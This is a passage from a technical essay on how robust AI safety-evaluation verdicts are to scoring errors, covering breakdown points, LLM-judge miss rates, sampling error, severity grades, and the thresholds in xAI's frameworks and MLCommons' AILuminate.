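Instead of choosing ε first, an analyst can ask how large it must be before "below 4%" no longer follows from the record. Setting each formula for the highest rate equal to the limit L and solving for ε gives:

| Assumption | Largest ε at which the verdict holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | 1 − q/L | 25% |
| Replacement corruption | L − q | 1% |
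| Unfamiliar deployment cases | (L − q)/(1 − q) | 1.03% |

Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, extended Horowitz and Manski's question about extreme values to any conclusion and to several assumptions at once. They start from the conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that still support it. With two assumptions, the answer is a curve they call the breakdown frontier.

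Suppose the testers in the example worry about both replaced test results and unfamiliar deployment cases. If each affects 0.5% of cases, the highest possible rate is 0.995 × 3.5% + 0.5%, or 3.98%, and the model just passes. If each affects 1%, the highest possible rate is 4.96%. Along the frontier, allowing for more of one kind of error means allowing for almost exactly that much less of the other.

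Weaker conclusions can hold even when the assumptions behind them are further from true. Masten and Poirier studied wages in northern Uganda, where rebels had abducted many young people to serve as soldiers. Their best estimate was that 67% of people would earn more if they were not abducted. The claim that at least 10% would earn more held even under large departures from the study's assumptions, while the claim of at least half held only under small ones. Likewise, the conclusion "below 6%" would hold in the example with up to 3% of results replaced, instead of 1%.

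Masten and Poirier also warn that a conclusion may be robust by one measure of error and fragile by another, and the gap between 25% and 1% is a clear example.

### Why the mixture forgives so much

Suppose the true failure rate is 4%, so 1,000 attempts contain 40 failures, but the record shows only 30. Under replacement corruption, ten wrong verdicts, or 1% of the results, are enough to produce this gap.

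In Huber's mixture, false results replace real ones at random, whether or not the attempt failed. To hide ten failures on average, the scoring program would have to ignore 250 randomly chosen attempts and record each as a pass. On average, 240 of those attempts really were passes, so only ten verdicts would be wrong, the same number as if the program had misrecorded just ten failures. But all 250 count as false results under the mixture. With ε at 2%, the program ignores only 20 attempts, which contain fewer than one failure on average.

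The mixture is therefore a reasonable model of a script that crashes at random and records a pass, but a poor model of a judge that misses subtle harm, because that judge's errors occur on the harmful answers. A judge that catches 75% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one would turn a true failure rate of 4% into a recorded rate of 3%. An audit that compares verdicts with the truth counts wrong verdicts, so its estimate of ε belongs in the replacement formula.

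A judge can miss far more than a quarter of the cases it is meant to detect. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18–48% in the longest third. These judges were assessing task success rather than harm, but if a safety judge missed harm in long transcripts at the same rates, a recorded failure rate of 3% could mean a true rate of 6% to 16%.

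Simulations with random errors can be too reassuring for the same reason. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, tested its conclusions by flipping labels at random 1,000 times, at error rates at or above those estimated from observed disagreements. The ranking of models hardly changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. As the paper acknowledges, the test doesn't rule out systematic bias in the judge.

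Rechecking only the recorded failures doesn't settle the verdict, because it can't find failures that were missed. If all the recorded failures in the example prove genuine, the range under replacement narrows only from 1–5% to 3–5%.

### Sampling error in 1,000 attempts

The calculations so far assume a very large test. With 30 failures in 1,000 attempts, sampling error alone can change the verdict. If the true rate were exactly 4%, a test of this size would still show 30 or fewer failures about 6% of the time.

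Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a rule for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit, with at most a chosen risk of certifying a model that isn't. For a perfect judge and a 5% risk, the recorded rate must be below

L − 1.645 × √(L(1 − L)/n),

where n is the number of attempts. With a limit of 4% and 1,000 attempts, this is 2.98%. A model with 29 failures passes and one with 30 does not, even if every result is correct.

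A larger test leaves some room for wrong results. With 300 failures in 10,000 attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate behind the record is below about 3.3%. Using that figure in place of 3% gives these limits:

| Assumption | Unlimited attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | 25% | 18% | None |
| Replacement corruption | 1% | 0.7% | None |
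| Unfamiliar deployment cases | 1.03% | 0.7% | None |

These limits are lower confidence bounds because the error fraction that overturns a verdict is an estimate. *Inference After Model Refutation* (2026) constructs similar bounds for economic models to show how far an assumption can fail before a conclusion no longer holds.

If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can do better than a worst case. By the formula given earlier for judge errors, if the judge catches a share t of harmful answers and flags a share f of harmless ones, a true rate of L gives an expected recorded rate of

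f + (t − f)L,

and Feng, Shen and colleagues use this as the new limit before subtracting an allowance for sampling error. That allowance also covers uncertainty about t and f.

Suppose people check a separate set of answers and find that the judge caught 45 of 50 harmful ones and flagged 5 of 500 harmless ones. The new limit is 0.01 + 0.89 × 4%, or 4.6%, which falls to 3.2% after the allowance for 1,000 attempts. The model with 30 recorded failures now passes. It did not pass with a perfect judge, because none of the 30 failures could then be a false alarm.

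This correction works only if the rates t and f also hold for the model under test. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, four agents produced different kinds of transcripts, and the judge's accuracy depended on the kind. Correcting every agent with the same two rates left average errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. Having people check a random sample of each agent's transcripts kept the average error below 0.3 points.

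### Severity grades

Grades have the same problem as verdicts, but ε and ρ give different bounds. Suppose a judge grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 10. The recorded mean is 0.3, the limit is 0.45, and at least 2% of the recorded grades are 0.

With a W1 budget of 0.1 points, the true mean is at most 0.4, so the model passes. With 2% of grades replaced, some recorded 0s may really be 10s. The true mean could then be 0.3 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.5, so the verdict is undecided.

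Under Huber's mixture, the highest possible mean is the average after discarding the lowest 2% of the recorded grades. This is 0.3/0.98, or 0.31, so the model passes easily. The lowest possible mean is the average after discarding the highest 2%. Both are one-sided trimmed means, and Horowitz and Manski show that the range between them is finite even on a scale with no maximum.

This is consistent with the earlier result that contamination can move the mean without limit, because that result describes what could happen before anyone sees the data, when a false grade might be a million. Once analysts have the record, they know its largest values and can calculate the effect of removing them. The range can still be very wide if the record contains a grade of a million.

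The verdict on mean severity holds for a shift of up to 0.15 points or for replacement of up to 1.5% of the grades. If both can occur, it holds as long as

0.3 + ρ + 10ε < 0.45.

With ρ at 0.1, less than 0.5% of the grades may be replaced.

As with ratings from 1 to 5, treating a small shift as replacement weakens the guarantee. If a judge grades a tenth of the answers 1 point too low, a shift budget of 0.1 covers the error, and the highest possible mean is 0.4. Treating the same error as replacement requires an ε of 10%, which raises the highest possible mean to 1.3.

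### Thresholds that organisations have published

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists twelve AI developers with published policies on severe risks. One is xAI, the developer of Grok.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The framework states no allowance for scoring errors beside either number.

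The omission could matter for the first condition. If 2% of results may be wrong, a developer who wants to be sure that the true rate is below 5% needs a recorded rate below 4.9% under Huber's mixture, but below 3% under replacement corruption. A model that answered 4% of the restricted queries would therefore pass under Huber's mixture, while the verdict under replacement corruption would be undecided. The second condition is so loose that an error of 2 points would rarely change whether a model meets it.

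Scoring error may not be the main weakness of these thresholds. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, criticised an earlier version with the same conditions. It complained that xAI hadn't said whether its model met the first condition, and argued that meeting the conditions would be little evidence of safety anyway.

The replacement, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and contains neither number. It says xAI applies a "margin of security" and considers how reliable its evaluation methods were, but it doesn't quantify either, so a reader can't calculate how many wrong results would change a decision.

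The safety benchmark AILuminate, run by the consortium MLCommons, grades a system "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are violating. Even a system with no recorded violations might not qualify, because replacing 1 result in 1,000 is enough to hide a violation rate of 0.1%.

The lower grades compare a system with a reference system. "Very Good" requires less than half as many violations as the reference, and "Good" covers 0.5 to 1.5 times as many. The ratio doesn't change if a judge misses the same share of violations in both systems, but false alarms do change it. Suppose a system's true rate is 1%, the reference's is 4%, and the judge catches every violation but also flags 2% of harmless responses. The recorded rates are 2.98% and 5.92%, so the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.503, and the grade drops from "Very Good" to "Good". MLCommons calculates error bands from its judge's error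 rates, and a band can cover more than one grade.

### What if ε and ρ are guesses?

The record alone can't supply ε or ρ, so a developer could object that nobody knows them and the ranges only replace one guess with another. The guarantees about deployment in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also require a known limit on the difference between test and deployment.

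Horowitz and Manski reply that reporting a single robust estimate also assumes a limit on the errors, because without one the estimate could be wrong by any amount. A median's breakdown point of one half is reassuring only if you believe that fewer than half of the results are false. Reporting a failure rate of 3% with no range requires the strongest assumption, that ε is zero or that the errors cancel out.

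The analyst can also try a range of values for ε. Horowitz and Manski cite a robust statistics textbook that considers 1–10% gross errors normal in routine data. For the model with a recorded rate of 3%, the highest possible rate under Huber's mixture is 3.3% even at ε = 10%, so the model passes throughout that range. Under replacement corruption, the highest possible rate is already 4% at ε = 1%, so the verdict is undecided throughout. Here it matters more whether errors can be concentrated among failures than how common they are.

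Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, reports a range of this kind for trends in AI benchmarks. A language model had labelled thousands of papers, and Wang calculated how far the trends could change if up to 5% of the labels in each of two periods were wrong in the worst direction. The share of benchmarks that test agents had risen by 19.3 percentage points, and the true rise would still be at least 9.3 points. The share with model-generated material had risen by 1.8 points, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 8.2 points to a rise of 11.8. Wang calls the 5% hypothetical, but it shows that the second finding depends much more on accurate labels than the first.

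Outside evidence can make some values more plausible than others. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study differences between test and deployment that a model's inputs don't reveal. They can't measure the effect of these unseen factors directly, so they use the observed data to judge how strong the factors could plausibly be. If the correct answers are known for some deployment data, they can also work out how strong the factors would have to be to explain the model's actual performance.

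A developer could still choose a convenient range after seeing the results. Ameur and colleagues therefore accept a limit on how far judges' errors depend on each other only if it is based on outside calibration, separate experiments or a range registered in advance. Without one of these, they recommend showing how the result changes with the assumed limit and not certifying any ranking.

If a report includes the error fraction that would overturn the verdict, readers can choose for themselves which assumption to accept. An auditor can test a claim such as "Below 4%, provided that fewer than 1% of the results are missed failures." If the test is large enough to ignore sampling error, finding no missed failures in about 300 randomly chosen results would support the condition with 95% confidence.
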